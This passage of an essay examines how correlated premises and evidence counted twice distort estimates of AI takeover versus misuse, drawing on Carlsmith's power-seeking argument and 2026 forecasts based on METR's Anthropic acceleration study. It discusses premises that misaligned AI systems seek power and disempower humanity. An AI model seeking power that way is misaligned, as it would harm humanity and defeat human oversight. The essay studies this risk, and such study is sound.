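T ranks first if the correlation is below about 0.35, and it ranks below M if the correlation is above about 0.54. Two people who agree on the priors and the strength of every argument could still disagree about which scenario is most likely because they judge the overlap differently.

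### Premises that takeover arguments share

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2022) sets out the argument for takeover risk as a chain of premises, which can be shortened to three: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable and can plan strategically; (2) it is much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy; and (3) the power-seeking systems that people deploy disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. Carlsmith puts the probability that all three are true at about 5%. This estimate excludes scenarios in which AI gives the wrong people power, so it covers T but not M.

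Ignoring dependence can make takeover look too likely to someone adding up arguments, but too unlikely to someone multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. The probability of a chain is the probability of the first premise, times that of the second given the first, and so on. If someone uses the plain probability of each premise instead, and the premises tend to be true together, the product is too low. For example, if two premises each have a probability of 50%, the probability that both are true is 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they are always both true or both false.

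Uncertainty about the premises can be correlated too. When Carlsmith tried low and high estimates for the premises, the final probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Sampling the estimates at random narrowed this range a little, but Carlsmith notes that the sampling missed certain kinds of correlation. For example, suppose each of three premises has a probability of either 20% or 60%, and both values are equally plausible. If the three vary independently, all of them are high only one time in eight, and the average product is 6.4%. If all three depend on the answer to one underlying question, they are all high half the time, and the average product is 11.2%.

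*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises and includes a table matching the two. One claim is that AI will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Another is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. A reader who treated Carlsmith's report and the review as two separate arguments for takeover would count the same chain of reasoning twice. Any new evidence the review adds about individual premises should still count.

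Arguments for expecting misuse rely on much the same premise about capability, since an AI system that is good at strategy and persuasion would also be useful to a person trying to seize power. Double counting evidence of rapid progress would then inflate both T and M at the expense of N, much as in the example with even overlap.

Testimony can overlap just as arguments can. Franzen traces a wave of alarm in September 2026 largely to the researcher Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to pace their work. All three had inside knowledge, which makes their views more informative than those of most outsiders.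 But they had worked at the same company, so they had probably seen some of the same evidence. Their combined warnings are therefore likely to be weaker evidence than three independent ones.

### Premises that skeptical arguments share

Several skeptical arguments assume that success at well-defined tasks does not carry over to open-ended work. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) raises a similar doubt about AI research, where much of the evidence of faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. If skill at such tasks does carry over, both objections weaken together.

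*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) recounts a different kind of objection, from a reader of Patel's essay who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress the essay describes. This is an observation about open-ended work, so it adds separate evidence for the skeptical premise instead of repeating it, though one person's experience is weak evidence.

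Agreement among forecasters can also make the skeptical case look stronger than it is. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* examines a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The superforecasters gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Subject experts generally gave higher estimates, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. According to the analysis, there is limited evidence that superforecasters' greater accuracy extends to technical fields such as AI.

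Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters underestimated it the most. The general public and AI experts also underestimated it, though the experts did better. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Since most of the forecasts erred in the same direction, a large number of cautious forecasts provided only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones would have. The forecasters may have shared an assumption, such as that progress would continue at its earlier pace, though the errors could have other causes.

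These forecasts could at least be checked. Todd suggests a simple recalibration: anyone who had assumed that what company leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. But that correction applies to the pace of AI progress, not to the likelihood of takeover or misuse once the progress has happened.

### The forecast changes of November 2026

In November 2026, two prominent forecasts for highly capable AI shifted to earlier dates. Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

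The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made the more detailed change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose on its own over the best human researchers without AI. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

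Someone weighing T and M against N might take the two forecasts and the news report as three separate reasons to expect very capable AI soon. How separate they are depends largely on one document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. As Lorica describes, a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

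The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of a speedup of 1.4, it would account for a speedup of only about 1.3.

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project call METR's report the "single biggest source" of the change in their forecast. They infer from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They then used the new evidence once, as Bayes' rule requires, by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027.

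Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extends the recent pace of progress, another people's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and a third Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated. A fourth can use the same self-reports as the second. When methods share data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent methods. But Lifland and colleagues compare the dates without multiplying the methods together as if they were independent, so the overlap alone does not show double counting.

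Their forecasts had also begun to move before METR's report. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The original model relied on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) thought this method had "huge weaknesses", so in August they added two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their software engineers. Revenue doesn't depend on METR's tests, so adding it made the evidence more varied.

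Patel relied less on METR. The essay cites METR's report first, but the report came out only eight days before the essay, and Patel describes a change of mind over three months. Patel gives great weight to mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The essay also cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

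Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with researching and writing the essay. This makes it more likely that the two forecasts share some reasoning, but it does not show how much.

Croxton's article is harder to classify as new evidence or repetition. It is about AI speeding up research and possibly creating a runaway loop, a subject close to that of METR's report, but this doesn't show that the experts relied on METR. A reader would need to know what their forecasts are based on before deciding how to count them.

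### How one finding can seem like several

On the day METR published its finding, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. Lorica summarized METR's assessment the next day. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Kokotajlo and Lifland, whom Cotra thanks for comments, published their own forecast four days later.

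Suppose a reader gives superhuman AI by 2028 prior odds of 1 to 4, and METR's finding has a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct odds are then 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the reader counts METR's report and three commentaries on it as four independent findings, each with a ratio of 2, the odds become 16 to 4, or 80%, and the reader wrongly concludes that superhuman AI by 2028 is more likely than not.

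Commentaries do add some evidence. An expert who checks METR's reasoning might find a mistake, so the reasoning is more likely to be sound if several experts accept it. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. People who have read only the public version can't check the redacted evidence, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

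METR's access also produced some evidence on the other side. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review and the assessment address different questions, but they came out on the same day and drew on the same private access, so an error in the data could affect both.

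Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that METR's findings are consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks why people needed METR to convince them, and argues that many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Because this evidence overlaps, the likelihood ratio of METR's report must be judged *given* the companies' earlier statements. The report can therefore justify a larger change in forecast for someone who suspected the companies of exaggerating than for someone who already believed them, because METR checked their claims against internal data.

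### Arguments with separate support

Some of the evidence for rapid progress would still hold even if METR had made an error. The last column of this table is an inference from each item's source.

| Evidence | Origin of the data | Would it stand if METR had overestimated the speedup? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Futures Project's model, matched to METR's estimate | Anthropic, through METR | No |
| Cotra's argument that Anthropic has crossed its threshold | Anthropic, through METR | Mostly not |
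| The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Mostly |
| Growing use of coding agents at OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes |
| Solutions to open problems in mathematics | Published proofs | Yes |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of publicly available models. These results come from different data than METR's study of Anthropic, but the two are only partly independent because METR could make similar mistakes in both. The results appeared on November 20, after the AI Futures Project and Patel had published their forecasts, so a reader can add them to those forecasts without counting them twice.

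It is also a mistake to discount every argument because some of them overlap. In the example with uneven overlap, the five arguments for T restate one point, so each should get a fifth of its naive weight. Applying that discount to the two independent arguments for M as well gives 17% for T, 7% for M and 76% for N. N correctly leads, but M should have 29% and rank ahead of T. No discount applied equally to every argument can put M ahead of T, because the naive evidence for T is stronger, at 1,024 to 1 against 9 to 1.

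Two pieces of evidence can depend on the same premise even if they share no data. The mathematical proofs don't rely on METR's data, but they bear on AI research only if skill at well-defined problems carries over to it. Patel argues that it does, because AI companies mostly care whether a new method works and care little about theory for its own sake. METR's estimate also comes from well-defined tasks, so if Patel is wrong, both the proofs and the estimate become weaker evidence that AI will soon automate research.

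People can also draw different conclusions from much the same evidence. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published three weeks after METR's report, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's odds are about 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are more than 1 to 1, so they differ by more than a factor of four.

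Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed how well future AI systems would treat people, and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. These questions are central to the choice between T and N, and evidence about the speed of progress is little help in answering them. A forecaster could count METR's report only once, predict the right date for superhuman AI, and still rank T and N in the wrong order.
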